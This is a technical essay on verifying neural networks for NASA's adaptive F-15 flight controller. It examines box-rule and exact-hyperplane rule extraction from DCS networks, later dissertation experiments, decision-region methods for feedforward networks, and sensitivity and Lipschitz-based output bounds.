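Gaps could account for a shortfall of this size. Suppose a cell holds *n* training flowers and a new flower comes from the same cell. Each of the *n* + 1 flowers is equally likely to have the longest petals and equally likely to have the shortest, so the new one falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(*n* + 1). With 40 training flowers in each of three cells, that is about 5 percent for one measurement. If the four measurements varied independently, the new flower would be inside all four ranges with probability (39/41)⁴, or 82 percent. The exact match with the published figure is a coincidence,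 because the number of cells is unknown and a flower's measurements rise and fall together, which makes misses rarer. The calculation still shows that a cell needs a lot of data before its ranges will contain nearly all new cases, and that each additional input increases the amount needed.

### The flight rules

The flight data came from West Virginia University's F-15 simulator and had seven inputs and 26 outputs. Five separate DCS networks shared the work, one for each of five force and moment coefficients. The network for the pitching moment took four inputs (Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip) and returned four values: $C_{m_\alpha}$ for the angle of attack, and one each for the canards, the stabilators and the pitch rate. Darrah and colleagues print its first three rules:

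| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| Angle of attack | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| Then $C_{m_\alpha}$ | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
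| Then canard value | −0.0026 to 0.0030 | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.0080 to 0.0167 |
| Then stabilator and pitch-rate values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule for cell 1 covers an aircraft flying at about three quarters of the speed of sound, between roughly 20,300 and 21,200 feet, with its nose a little over two degrees above the oncoming air and almost no sideslip. In those conditions, the value for $C_{m_\alpha}$ is between about 0.35 and 0.41, the value for the canards is close to zero, and the other two are exactly zero.

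The zeros for the stabilators make sense as corrections, because the DCS had learned nothing to add to the pre-trained network's value. If they were the derivatives themselves, the stabilators would have no effect on pitch, even though they are the aircraft's main pitch control. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, used the same simulator and describe the training targets as derivative errors, which supports this reading, although Darrah and colleagues call them simply derivatives. The rules also don't give units, so a reviewer can't tell whether angles are in radians or degrees. Williams-Hayes reports flight-measured corrections to the pitching-moment derivatives of less than 0.003, more than a hundred times smaller than the values for $C_{m_\alpha}$ in the rules. Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees would account for a factor of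 57.

The three boxes are small and do not overlap, and there are gaps between them. Cells 2 and 3 overlap slightly in altitude and Mach number but not in angle of attack. From cell 1 to cell 3 the Mach number rises while the altitude and angle of attack fall, which looks like a single shallow descent cut into three pieces. The simulator that Liu and colleagues used recorded 20 frames a second, so successive points lie very close together and the boxes fit tightly around the path. The limits are the extreme values on that path, which is why the original prints altitudes to a ten-thousandth of a foot. Williams-Hayes's automated test manoeuvres took place at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, which satisfies none of the three rules. Cell 1 requires at least 20,271 feet, and the other two require more speed. An unprinted rule may cover the condition, but the DCS would give an answer there even if no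 rule covered it.

Even inside a box, much of the space may contain no data. If the simulated aircraft always flew faster at lower altitudes, it never flew at both the lowest altitude and the lowest Mach number in cell 1's ranges, but the rule still covers that combination.

Darrah and colleagues give no fidelity figure for the flight rules. They explain that accuracy is harder to judge here than for the flower data, and propose looking at coverage and at the distance between the boxes and the true cell boundaries. Counting how often the network's output falls within the range in the rule's conclusion would not be enough, because a sufficiently wide range would always pass. A useful score would also have to report the width of the ranges. The range for $C_{m_\alpha}$ extends about 19 percent either side of its midpoint in cell 3, and about 8 percent in cell 1.

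### Fires, flowers and death rates

Fifteen years later the algorithm was still in use at West Virginia University. Elsarrar (2019), in *Rule Extraction and Insertion*, a doctoral dissertation that Darrah supervised, applied it to three sets of data, none of them from aircraft. The main results, before any changes to the training, were:

| Data | Inputs | Cells | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Agreement where both answered | Cases both answered |
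|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires | 12 | 12 | 73.5% | 75.8% | not given | not given |
| Forest fires | 2 (day of the week, rain) | 12 | 81.5% | 65.7% | not given | not given |
| Iris | 4 | 4 | 92.4% | 90.2% | not given | not given |
| County death rates | 12 | 15 | 65.2% | 67.4% | 99.4% | 89.8% |
| County death rates | 8 ("social" and "access") | 15 | 78.6% | 49.2% | 79.0% | 7.8% |
| County death rates | 4 ("access") | 4 | 73.0% | 56.4% | 98.0% | 30.6% |

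The forest-fire network predicted from weather and calendar data whether a fire had burned any land in a Portuguese park. Elsarrar tried networks of 3 to 16 cells and found that 12 worked best for both the network and the rules. He then chose day and rain as the best subset of inputs. Because he chose both the number of cells and the inputs by their test scores, the best results probably overstate performance on new data.

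In the 12-input run, the rules appear more accurate than the network they came from, possibly because their accuracy leaves out the cases that no rule covers. The decimals in the dissertation suggest that it does. For day and rain, the network's printed accuracy of 0.81538 equals 106 out of 130, and 130 is about a quarter of the 517 cases, the share that Elsarrar set aside for testing. The rules' 0.65672 equals 44 out of 67, and no other fraction of 130 or fewer cases gives that decimal. So the rules seem to have covered only 67 of the 130 test cases. If the other 63 count as failures, the rules' accuracy drops to 34 percent.

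The Iris figures are averages of ten runs, each tested on a random quarter of the flowers. If the 92.4 and 90.2 percent cover the same flowers, they are compatible with any fidelity from 82.6 to 97.8 percent, so Darrah and colleagues' 82 percent is still the only published fidelity figure for these rules on the Iris data. It comes from networks that may have had a different number of cells.

Only the death-rate data, covering about 3,000 US counties, allow a direct check of fidelity. The network had to classify each county's mortality as high, average or low. With all 12 inputs, both the rules and the network could classify 89.8 percent of the counties, and they agreed on 99.4 percent of those. Counting the unclassified counties as disagreements lowers fidelity to about 89 percent. The same calculation gives about 6 percent for the "social" and "access" inputs together.

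Accuracy figures can mislead when coverage is low, as an earlier round of tests shows. For the four "access" inputs (cars, internet speed, recreation and voter turnout), the rules scored 100 percent and the network 85.4 percent, but only 0.7 percent of the counties could be classified by both.

Gaps can hardly explain that, because with thousands of counties in a handful of cells, a new county should rarely fall outside the recorded ranges. One of the printed "access" rules admits counties where between 9.9 and 52.7 percent of households have one vehicle and voter turnout is between 27 and 86 percent, which must include a large share of the country. Conflicts between overlapping boxes seem a likelier cause, if the program left counties in those overlaps unclassified, but Elsarrar does not say how it treated them. He thought that overlap would become less likely with more inputs, and blamed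 the poor results on the different scales of the variables. After he converted the variables to a range of roughly 0 to 100, the share of counties classified using the four "social" inputs rose from 7.3 percent to 99 percent. The share for "access" rose only to the 30.6 percent in the table.

The scale of the inputs affects the network as well as the rules, because the network uses distance to find the nearest centroid. In raw units, a difference of 100 feet in altitude adds 10,000 to the squared distance between two flight conditions, and a difference of 0.1 in Mach number adds 0.01. A DCS working in those units would sort flight conditions by altitude and ignore speed. The printed flight rules suggest that this did not happen, because the altitude ranges of cells 2 and 3 overlap by 139 feet, and they would barely touch if altitude alone had decided the cells. Either the program rescaled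 the inputs first, or the overlap comes from recording the nearest centroids while they were still moving.

Elsarrar's main aim was the reverse, to give a network an expert's knowledge before training. He wrote the knowledge as box rules and used the middle of each box as a starting centroid. If extracted rules are used this way, the resulting cells differ from the original network's, because the rules do not contain enough information to recover it. In the three-centroid example, the middle of B's box is (3.75, 2) and the middle of C's is (2.45, 4.3). A network built from those points would assign (3.3, 3.6) to C, although the original network assigned it to B.

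Using the method to start training gave modest gains. On the Iris data, the network's average accuracy rose from 92.4 to 94.7 percent and the rules' from 90.2 to 94.2 percent. But Elsarrar used starting rules similar to those he had already extracted from the same flowers, rather than rules from a botanist, so the network started with information from the test data. The death-rate experiment is fairer because a specialist in the field supplied the rules. The network's accuracy rose from 65.2 to 71.2 percent with all 12 inputs but fell from 73.0 to 72.0 percent with the four "access" inputs. These are averages of five runs, and Elsarrar doesn't report how much the runs varied.

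### Whether a conclusion bounds the network's output

As the published steps read, the range in a conclusion such as "then $C_{m_\alpha}$ lies between 0.346 and 0.409" comes from the values recorded in the training data for that cell, which are the targets the network was supposed to learn. The algorithm's inputs are the centroids, the training data and the nearest centroid of each data point, but not the network's own outputs. The network may therefore send the controller a value outside the range, although a reviewer will take the range as a limit.

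It usually will return something else, because a DCS does not store its targets and look them up. In Bruske and Sommer's design each unit has a stored output *o<sub>i</sub>*, and the network adds up the stored outputs of the nearest unit and all the units linked to it, giving more weight to the closer ones:

$$y = \sum_i a_i\,o_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{\sigma\,\lVert v - w_i\rVert^2 + 1}$$

The constant *σ* sets how quickly a unit's influence fades with distance. During training, the program adjusts the stored outputs to reduce the error in the sum.

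The three-centroid example shows how far the network's output can depart from the rule. Suppose all three units are linked, each has a stored output of 0.3, and *σ* is 1. At A's three data points the network returns 0.232, 0.226 and 0.197. If these match the recorded targets exactly, the training error in the cell is zero and the box rule for A gives an output between 0.197 and 0.232. A's centroid, (1, 1), is well inside the box, but the weights there are 1, 0.091 and 0.056, and the network returns 0.344.

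The NASA version may have used a different formula, which Darrah and colleagues do not print. A common variant divides the sum by the total of the weights, so the output is an average and can't exceed the largest stored value. The rule can still fail with this variant, because the average includes neighbouring cells' values. If B's stored output is 0.5 and the other two are 0.2, an averaging network returns between 0.225 and 0.266 at A's three data points, but 0.289 at the corner of A's box, (2, 1.8).

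Flight data show the same difference between targets and outputs. Williams-Hayes observed that, in one automated manoeuvre, the DCS tended to smooth the derivative estimates it was learning from. Smoothing normally keeps an output within the range of the estimates, at least close to the data, so the rules' ranges may often have been right in practice. The published rules come with no test of this.

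The simplest repair would be to run the frozen network on the cell's data and take the minimum and maximum of its outputs. That range would at least describe the network, though only at the points tried. A guaranteed range requires a calculation over the whole box, much like the intervals in Thrun's method. Over A's box in the first example, the weight of A's unit must lie between 0.379 and 1, B's between 0.065 and 0.198, and C's between 0.043 and 0.089. With every stored output at 0.3, the network's output must lie between 0.146 and 0.386. This range is much wider than the rule's, partly because it allows combinations of weights that never occur together, but it holds for every input in the box.

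A box rule also does not show how much data it was made from. A rule from a cell with three training points has the same form as a rule from a cell with three thousand, and it may look more precise because its ranges are narrow. *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005), which covers work on the same network at West Virginia University, instead attaches a validity index to each DCS output. In experiments with the IFCS, a poor index marked regions where the data were sparse or the learning inadequate.

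## Rules that reproduce the cell boundaries exactly

A box rule goes wrong where the slanted edge of a cell cuts across the box. In 2005 the institute in Fairmont published a second algorithm, whose rules follow the slanted edges. Its developers reported that the new rules agreed with one instance of a trained DCS 100 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the box rules on the Iris flowers. The geometry of the exact rules supports a concern Darrah and colleagues raised in 2004, that an explicit description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights.

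### From centroids to inequalities

An input *x* belongs to cell *i* if no other centroid is nearer to it than *w<sub>i</sub>*. For any one rival centroid *w<sub>j</sub>*, that means

$$\lVert x - w_i\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert x - w_j\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out puts the term ‖*x*‖² on both sides, where it cancels. What remains is

$$2(w_j - w_i)\cdot x \;\le\; \lVert w_j\rVert^2 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2$$

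The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The left side is a weighted sum of the inputs and the right side is a fixed number, so the boundary is a straight line with two inputs and a plane with three. With more inputs it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, describe each cell as a convex region bounded by hyperplanes.

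In the three-centroid example, A is at (1, 1), B at (4, 2) and C at (2, 5). The difference between A and B is (3, 1), and their squared lengths are 2 and 20, so an input is nearer to A than to B when 6*x* + 2*y* ≤ 18, or 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9. The other two pairs work the same way:

| Cell | Exact rule's antecedent |
|---|---|
| A | 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9 and *x* + 4*y* ≤ 13.5 |
| B | 3*x* + *y* ≥ 9 and −2*x* + 3*y* ≤ 4.5 |
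| C | *x* + 4*y* ≥ 13.5 and −2*x* + 3*y* ≥ 4.5 |

These rules work for both points where the boxes failed. At (2.4, 1) the two sums for A are 8.2 and 6.4, within both limits. At (3.3, 3.6) the sums for B are 13.5 and 4.2, so the point belongs to B by a small margin. The three lines meet at about (2.05, 2.86) and divide the whole plane without gaps. A point exactly on a line satisfies two rules, so a program that implements the rules has to break ties as the network does.

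With *N* centroids, a rule needs at most *N* − 1 conditions, one for each centroid whose cell borders its own. Suppose the network adds a centroid D at (7, 3), beyond B as seen from A. An input is nearer to A than to D when 3*x* + *y* ≤ 14, but any input with 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9 already satisfies that, so the rule for A needs no condition for D.

The DCS records which cells are neighbours in the links between centroids. Elsarrar writes that the extraction algorithms worked on the network's weights and its connection matrix, the table of link strengths, so the geometric algorithm probably took its neighbours from there. That would be risky, because neighbouring cells with no data between them never get a link. If A and C had no link, A's rule would reduce to 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9 and C's to −2*x* + 3*y* ≥ 4.5. The point (1, 4.5), which is close to C's centroid and far from A's, would then satisfy both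 rules. It is safer to compare every pair of centroids and delete the redundant conditions by linear programming.

### More numbers than the network stores

Each condition in an exact rule needs one coefficient for each of the *d* inputs, plus a limit. The table compares the totals for the small example and for a network of 19 cells, the size that the DCS reached in one simulated run, with the four inputs of the pitching-moment network:

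| | Formula | 3 cells, 2 inputs | 19 cells, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid coordinates in the network | *Nd* | 6 | 76 |
| Limits in the box rules' antecedents | 2*Nd* | 12 | 152 |
| Conditions in the exact rules, at most | *N*(*N* − 1) | 6 | 342 |
| Numbers in those conditions, at most | *N*(*N* − 1)(*d* + 1) | 18 | 1,710 |

Two cells share each boundary, so a program could store each condition once. That would halve the last figure to 855 numbers, still 11 times as many as the centroids need. With two inputs, deleting redundant conditions helps a good deal, because a cell then has fewer than six neighbours on average, however many cells there are. With three or more inputs, every cell can border every other, so deletion would probably remove few conditions from a network with 19 cells and four inputs.

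The numbers in these rules add no information to what the network already stores, and a reader can calculate the centroids from them. The coefficients in A's rule, (3, 1) and (1, 4), are the steps from A to B and from A to C. Each boundary lies halfway along its step, so subtracting half the step's squared length from the limit gives the weighted sum at A itself. If A is at (*a*, *b*), then 3*a* + *b* = 9 − 5 = 4 and *a* + 4*b* = 13.5 − 8.5 = 5, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Adding each step to A gives B and C, so one rule is enough to recover all three centroids. Box rules discard too much information for a reader to recover the centroids, which is also why they are shorter.

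The flight network gives a better idea of what a reviewer would have to read. Darrah and colleagues print the ranges for each cell but not the centroids, so let the middles of the first two boxes stand in for them. Suppose also that the program treats 0.01 in Mach number, 100 feet of altitude and a tenth of a degree in either angle as equal distances. The condition that separates cell 1 from cell 2 is then

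$$0.0690\,h + 32.0\,\alpha - 252\,M - 3.7\,\beta \;\ge\; 1283$$

where *h* is the altitude in feet, *α* the angle of attack, *M* the Mach number and *β* the sideslip. In a 19-cell network, the rule for cell 1 could contain 18 conditions like this one. An engineer can compare "Mach 0.739 to 0.774" with a specification, but no specification limits a weighted sum of altitude, speed and two angles.

Rounding the coefficients for readability would make the rule inaccurate. If 0.0690 becomes 0.07, the left side rises by about 20 at these altitudes. Its value at the second centroid is only 32 below the limit, so the boundary moves more than halfway to that centroid.

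Elsarrar (2019) writes that people cannot easily understand the geometric algorithm's rules, but that a programmer can implement them and they then work like a fixed neural network. Taylor and Darrah (2005) argue in *Rule extraction as a formal method for the verification and validation* that rule extraction belongs among the formal methods, which use logic and discrete mathematics to specify and check software. Taylor's book also has a chapter on this idea. Exact rules suit formal methods much better than box rules do, because a proof about a box rule may not hold for the network. However, a checking program could work out the inequalities from the centroids itself, so extraction saves only one easy step.

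### What the 100 percent covers

The derivation proves that the rules and the network assign every input to the same cell, including untested inputs. Testing that agreement mainly checks for programming mistakes. If the network gives each input the category of its nearest centroid, as in the Iris test, the categories must match too.

An IFCS network, however, returns numbers, and in Bruske and Sommer's design those numbers blend the stored outputs of several units. In the earlier example of an averaging network, the stored output is 0.5 for B and 0.2 for the other two. The network returns 0.224 at A's centroid and 0.307 at (2.4, 1), which is also in cell A. A rule that placed both points in cell A and concluded "then the output is 0.2" would identify the cell correctly but give the wrong output for both points. A range such as "between 0.2 and 0.5" would be correct but much less informative.

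To match the numbers, the conclusion has to contain the blending formula:

$$y = \frac{0.2\,a_A + 0.5\,a_B + 0.2\,a_C}{a_A + a_B + a_C}$$

The weights *a* depend on the distances to all three centroids, so the finished rule repeats the network's own calculation after an "if" condition. Elsarrar's comparison with a fixed neural network would fit rules of this kind, but he doesn't specify whether the 100 percent refers to cells, categories or numbers. The difference matters for the F-15 because the flight controller received the derivatives but not the cell they came from.

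Even a reviewer who knew the blending formula would find the boundaries useful, because the output can jump there. When an input crosses from one cell to the next, a different set of linked units contributes to the sum.

The claim also covers only one instance of the network. In the earlier example of a learning step, the input (2, 0.6) moved A's centroid to (1.1, 0.96) and B's to (3.98, 1.986). This changes the condition 3*x* + *y* ≤ 9 to 2.88*x* + 1.026*y* ≤ 8.83, which moves the point (2.7, 1) from B to A. Exact rules for a DCS that is learning in flight therefore go out of date with the next training example, as does any proof based on them.

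### Using exact rules to repair the boxes

Elsarrar also reports that the exact rules can help refine the box rules in a two-step process. He does not describe the steps, but the small example shows what such a refinement could achieve.

A weighted sum over a box takes its highest and lowest values at corners, so checking one corner per condition shows whether a box lies inside its cell. The box for cell B runs from 3 to 4.5 in *x* and from 1 to 3 in *y*. The smallest value of 3*x* + *y* there is 10, above the required 9, and the largest value of −2*x* + 3*y* is 3, below the limit of 4.5, so the whole box is inside cell B.

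C's box fails the test. Its lower right corner, (3.4, 3.6), gives −2*x* + 3*y* = 4.0, but cell C requires at least 4.5, so that corner belongs to B. We can trim the box in two ways, but each excludes a training point. Lowering the upper limit on *x* to 3.15 excludes (3.4, 4.5), and raising the lower limit on *y* to 3.77 excludes (1.5, 3.6). Splitting the box in two keeps all the data and removes the overlap, but adds a rule.

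With *y* no higher than 1.8, the upper limit on *x* for A's box can rise from 2 to 2.4 before the box touches the boundary with B. The box then covers the point (2.4, 1), which had fallen into a gap. The rules would still be simple ranges and would never cover an input from another cell. Gaps would remain along the slanted edges, and the ranges in the conclusions would still need to be corrected separately.

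### Decision regions of feedforward networks

Researchers had already tried to recover slanted boundaries from feedforward networks, which pass signals through layers of units, as the IFCS's pre-trained network does. This is easier for the DCS because its centroids define its cells. Reed and Marks describe how to build a layered network that forms the same cells as a given set of centroids, but finding a trained network's regions from its weights is harder.

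Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, extract rules whose conditions are weighted sums, which they call oblique rules. They demonstrate the method on data about heart disease in 297 patients:

1. They trained a network with four hidden units and a penalty on the size of the weights, then removed the connections with small weights. Two hidden units and ten connections were left.
2. They divided the values of one hidden unit into two intervals and those of the other into three, choosing the intervals so that they still separated the patients by class.
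3. They wrote rules for the combinations of intervals, then replaced each hidden unit with its weighted sum of inputs.

The result was two rules and a default. The main condition is a weighted sum of seven inputs, five of which can only be 0 or 1, so fixing those five leaves something much shorter. For a man with chest pain unrelated to angina, and with the other yes-or-no inputs at 0, the rules predict no heart disease if

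blood pressure + 21.87 × ST depression ≤ 124.97

where ST depression is a measurement from an electrocardiogram. A pressure of 120 with a depression of 0.2 gives 124.4 and a prediction of no disease, while a depression of 0.3 gives 126.6 and the opposite prediction. For a woman in the same position the limit is 161.09. A doctor could read and dispute such a rule, but it takes 24 sets of them to cover every combination of the yes-or-no inputs.

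The rules and the pruned network each classified 86.14 percent of the training patients and 80 percent of the test patients correctly. Setiono and Liu caution that the two may not be equally accurate on new patients. The form of the rules is exact in this case because the other hidden unit depends only on the patient's sex, so the network's own boundary is one straight line for men and another for women. The positions of the lines are approximate because the method set them using the training patients. The method also requires special training and pruning, so it can't be used on a finished network.

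Melnik and Pollack (1999) computed a network's decision regions from its trained weights. Their decision intersection boundary algorithm applies to threshold networks, whose hidden units are either on or off. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane, and the output can change only on these hyperplanes. The algorithm therefore calculates where the hyperplanes intersect and keeps the points and edges at which the output changes. These enclose the decision regions, and the output is constant within each region.

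The regions revealed faults that ordinary tests could have missed. A network with 80 hidden units had learned to recognise points within a circle of radius 1. Its main region approximated the circle well, but the network also classified points in other regions, at least 50 units away, as inside. Another network, with 100 hidden units, had learned a four-dimensional sphere centred on the origin. The smallest box around its region ran from −4.45 to 6.47 along the first input and from −7.93 to 6.07 along the fourth, so the region was lopsided. A box can also be useless as a summary of a region. A network that predicted the direction of the S&P 500 share index had 28 regions among its training data, and the box around one filled the entire input space.

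Each analysis took under ten seconds on a Pentium II computer, but the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 hidden units and four inputs, up to 3.9 million sets of four hyperplanes can intersect. With five inputs, the most any IFCS sub-network used, up to 75 million sets of five can intersect.

Melnik and Pollack's example networks were trained with S-shaped hidden units, but the algorithm treated those units as on-off switches. The regions are therefore exact for the simplified network but may be wrong for the original. Suppose an output is on when the values of two hidden units add up to more than 1.2, and the units receive sums of 3 and −0.5. As switches, they give 1 + 0 = 1, so the output is off. With the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), they give 0.95 + 0.38 = 1.33, so the output is on. The pre-trained network's tanh units would raise the same problem.

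In *Explanation from Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis partly funded by Rolls-Royce, Corbett-Clark (1998) replaces each S-shaped curve with a chain of straight pieces that can approximate it as closely as the user likes. For tanh, pieces 0.5 wide between −3 and 3, with a flat line at either end, stay within about 0.024 of the curve. But each hidden unit then cuts the input space in 13 places instead of one.

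Corbett-Clark objects to explanations that are not equivalent to the network, and considers rules with a separate range for each input "intrinsically poor" at describing a network's boundaries. However, he uses the exact boundary to find short rules rather than presenting it as the explanation. These rules are safe but may be incomplete, so the reviewer gets no answer for an input that no rule covers, which is better than a wrong answer. Each rule uses the city-block distance from a typical case, calculated by adding up the differences in each input. In the three-cell example, such a rule around A's centroid would be "if |*x* − 1| + |*y* − 1| ≤ 1.66, then A". It covers a diamond that lies entirely inside cell A and takes up about 60 percent of the cell's area in the square from 0 to 5. His final explanation for a heart-disease network consisted of two rules of this kind, as did the one for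 a diabetes network.

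## How strongly outputs respond to inputs and weights

Rules for a cell, whether exact or approximate, show where an answer applies but not how quickly it changes. A reviewer can calculate this directly for the pre-trained network, because the network is a formula with a slope at every point. In the 2002 guide by Mackall and colleagues, designers use sensitivity analysis to look for sudden changes in the network's outputs, and testers apply it to the flight controller's gains to find how large an error in the aerodynamic derivatives the aircraft can tolerate. Johann Schumann, a computer scientist at Ames, wrote the appendix that contains most of the guide's mathematics.

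### The slope of a tanh network

For a function of one input, Schumann defines sensitivity as the change in the output divided by the change in the input that caused it. As the change in the input shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the slope of the function.

A network with one layer of tanh units computes

$$u_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad y = \sum_j v_j \tanh u_j$$

Its sensitivity to input *x<sub>i</sub>* takes three steps to work out:

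1. Raising *x<sub>i</sub>* by a small amount *δ* raises the sum *u<sub>j</sub>* by *w<sub>ji</sub>δ*.
2. The slope of tanh at *u* is 1 − tanh² *u*, so the value of unit *j* changes by (1 − tanh² *u<sub>j</sub>*)*w<sub>ji</sub>δ*.
3. The output multiplies each unit's value by *v<sub>j</sub>* and adds the results.

Dividing by *δ* gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\,(1 - \tanh^2 u_j)\,w_{ji}$$

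The factor in brackets shows how close unit *j* is to levelling off. It is 1 when *u<sub>j</sub>* is 0 and 0.07 when *u<sub>j</sub>* is 2, so a unit with large weights may still have almost no effect on the slope.

Take the network

$$y = 1.2\tanh(0.8x_1 - 0.5x_2) - 0.7\tanh(0.3x_1 + x_2)$$

The network's sensitivity to *x*₁ is 0.96*s*₁ − 0.21*s*₂, and its sensitivity to *x*₂ is −0.6*s*₁ − 0.7*s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the bracketed factors of the two units.

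| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Sensitivity to *x*₁ | Sensitivity to *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −1.30 |
| (2, 0) | 0.151 | 0.712 | −0.005 | −0.59 |
| (2, 2) | 0.712 | 0.022 | 0.68 | −0.44 |
| (4, −1.2) | 0.002 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| (2.5, 4) | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.96 | −0.60 |

At (2, 0) the two units almost cancel, so the output hardly responds to *x*₁. The output responds strongly to *x*₁ at (2, 2), even though *x*₁ has the same value there, so someone who checked only (2, 0) would underestimate its effect.

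When a network has several outputs, its sensitivities form a table called the Jacobian matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The specification for the pre-trained network requires 34 sets of training data with three to five inputs each. If each set trained one output, there are 102 to 170 sensitivities to examine at every flight condition. Schumann suggests either using the largest entry as an overall measure or plotting one output against one or two inputs. The largest entry can be misleading because the entries have different units. For example, a sensitivity to altitude is 1,000 times larger per thousand feet than per foot. Multiplying each sensitivity by the likely error of its sensor before comparing them removes this problem.

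### Local values, averages and guaranteed limits

Each figure in the table gives the sensitivity at one point. An average over many points describes the network's typical behaviour, and a guaranteed limit covers every point in a region. A reviewer needs to know which of these a report gives, since the three can differ widely.

The example network's sensitivity to *x*₁ averages 0.31 over the nine points where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are each −2, 0 or 2, with individual values from −0.02 to 0.75. Over the whole square spanned by these points, the sensitivity ranges from about −0.13 to 0.95, so the nine points substantially underestimate the maximum. Positive and negative sensitivities can also cancel, so an input with a strong effect in both directions can average zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but still does not show the worst case.

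The output's sensitivity to *x*₁ can be bounded without sampling. Because *s*₁ and *s*₂ always lie between 0 and 1, the sensitivity 0.96*s*₁ − 0.21*s*₂ always lies between −0.21 and 0.96. An error of 0.1 in *x*₁ therefore changes the output by less than 0.1, whatever the flight condition. Within the square, the sums *u*₁ and *u*₂ stay between −2.6 and 2.6, so *s*₁ and *s*₂ stay above 0.021 and the limits narrow to −0.19 and 0.96. The lower limit is still looser than the true minimum of −0.13 because the calculation treats the units as independent, as Thrun's intervals do.

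Schumann's example shows why the worst case matters. He trained a network with eight hidden units on 656 evenly spaced points from a function of two inputs. The function has two nearly flat areas with a steep but smooth transition between them, a shape he thought might occur where an aircraft passes from subsonic to supersonic flight. The network's sensitivity was low over the flat areas and high in the transition, where he advised a close analysis. The network was also short of data by the guide's rule of thumb, which calls for 100 training examples per weight for an error of 1 percent. It had 32 weights and constant terms, so 656 examples are only about 20 for each.

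Sampling sensitivities can miss a narrow transition. Suppose an output follows tanh(50(*m* − 1)), where *m* is the Mach number. The sensitivity is 50 at Mach 1 but below 0.01 at Mach 0.9 and 1.1, so a reviewer who sampled at Mach 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 would find four slopes near zero. The reviewer could still detect the transition from the outputs, which rise from about −1 to +1 between Mach 0.9 and 1.1, an average slope of about 10. Comparing the outputs at neighbouring points is therefore useful alongside checking the slopes.

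Mackall and colleagues recommend making this kind of comparison between the wind-tunnel points. In their sample of training data, for one coefficient at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, the coefficient rises by 0.0002 per degree of sideslip up to 5 degrees, then falls by 0.0011 per degree from 5 to 10. A tanh network can only round off that corner, so its largest errors may well be there. Their test data fall between the training points but appear to be linearly interpolated from them. At 6.25 degrees, halfway between two training points, the test value is −0.000415, and the average of the two training values is −0.000414. Such a test can catch a network that oscillates between its training points, but it can't show whether the aircraft's actual coefficient varies linearly between those points.

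### Turning slopes into a proof

A limit on the slope also limits the error between test points. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, an engineer at the aerospace company Goodrich, used this idea to verify neural networks intended to replace look-up tables in aircraft fuel gauges. In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent owned by Simmonds Precision Products, he argues that a trained network with fixed weights is as predictable as a table and should be no harder to certify. The only substantial difference he sees is that values interpolated from a table always stay within the range of the surrounding entries, while a network's output might not. His method establishes limits on the network's output without considering how the network was trained.

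It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number *K* such that the output never changes by more than *K* times the distance between two inputs. Zakrzewski calculates it from the weights. For one layer of tanh units, one of his formulas is

$$K = \sum_j |v_j| \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_{ji}^2}$$

For the example network this gives 1.2 × 0.943 + 0.7 × 1.044 = 1.86. Another of his formulas, which uses the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, gives 1.56. The steepest slope in any direction is 1.50, at (0, 0), so both values are valid upper bounds, and the second is only 0.06 too high.

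The procedure for limiting the output is:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input. The software must clip any input outside them.
2. Divide the resulting box into small rectangular cells with a grid, and run the network at every grid point.
3. For each cell, average the outputs at its corners and call the result *ȳ*.
4. The output anywhere in the cell then lies between *ȳ* − *KD* and *ȳ* + *KD*, where *D* is the average distance from one corner to all the corners, counting itself.
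5. Take the lowest and highest limits over all the cells. If they are too far apart, use a finer grid.

Suppose a network has one input, its output is 0.2 at *x* = 0 and 0.3 at *x* = 0.1, and *K* is 2. The output can change by at most 2 per unit of *x*, and it must be 0.3 at *x* = 0.1, so the highest value it can reach between these points is 0.35, at *x* = 0.075. By the same reasoning, the lowest is 0.15. Step 4 gives the same bounds, since *ȳ* is 0.25 and *KD* is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

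A reviewer cares more about the network's error than its output, and the patent has a more precise calculation for the error that also uses the slopes at the corners and a limit on how fast the slopes can change. For the example network, whose slope changes by at most 1.32 per unit of distance, a grid step of 0.1 leaves an uncertainty of ±0.16 by the simple method. In the more precise calculation, the network's curvature adds only ±0.007. The table's curvature also contributes, as does the difference between the network's slopes and the table's, which adds about 0.004 if the slopes agree to within 0.05 at the corners. Halving the step divides the curvature term by four but only halves the simple method's uncertainty.

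An interpolated table has no single slope at the boundaries between cells, so Zakrzewski handles each cell separately and chooses a grid that includes all the boundaries. He also extends the method to noisy sensors by adding a safe allowance of *K* times the largest possible noise. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the table or simulation, so if that describes the fuel tank wrongly, the network will be wrong too. A pre-trained network checked this way against the F-15's rectangular-nozzle data would have passed.

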